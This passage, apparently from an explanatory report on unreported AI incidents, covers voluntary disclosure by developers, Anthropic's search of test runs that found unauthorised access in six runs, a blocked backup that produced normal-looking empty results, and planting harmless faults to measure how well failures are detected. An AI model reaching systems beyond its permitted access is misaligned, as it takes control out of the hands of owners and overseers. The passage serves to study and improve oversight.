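An incident between companies can also be missing from the public record because the developer that discovered it kept it private. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome mandatory reporting and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to notify, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

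Searching old records can uncover some of the failures that went unnoticed. Anthropic examined 141,006 test runs and found unauthorised access in six of them, about one in 23,500. According to Infobae, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company had also searched hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases on Australian sites. Such a search finds only the type of failure it is designed to find, and only if the logs contain evidence of it. The blocked backup on Wu's Mac, for example, left empty results that looked normal.

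An owner can avoid the selection effect by planting harmless faults on known dates and recording when, if ever, someone reports them, so that unreported faults are counted too. Wu's team already plants faults to test its automatic checks. One of them raised no alarm, which led the team to discover that 67 checks had been doing nothing for months. The same method could measure how quickly people notice a false report, provided they don't know when to expect one.
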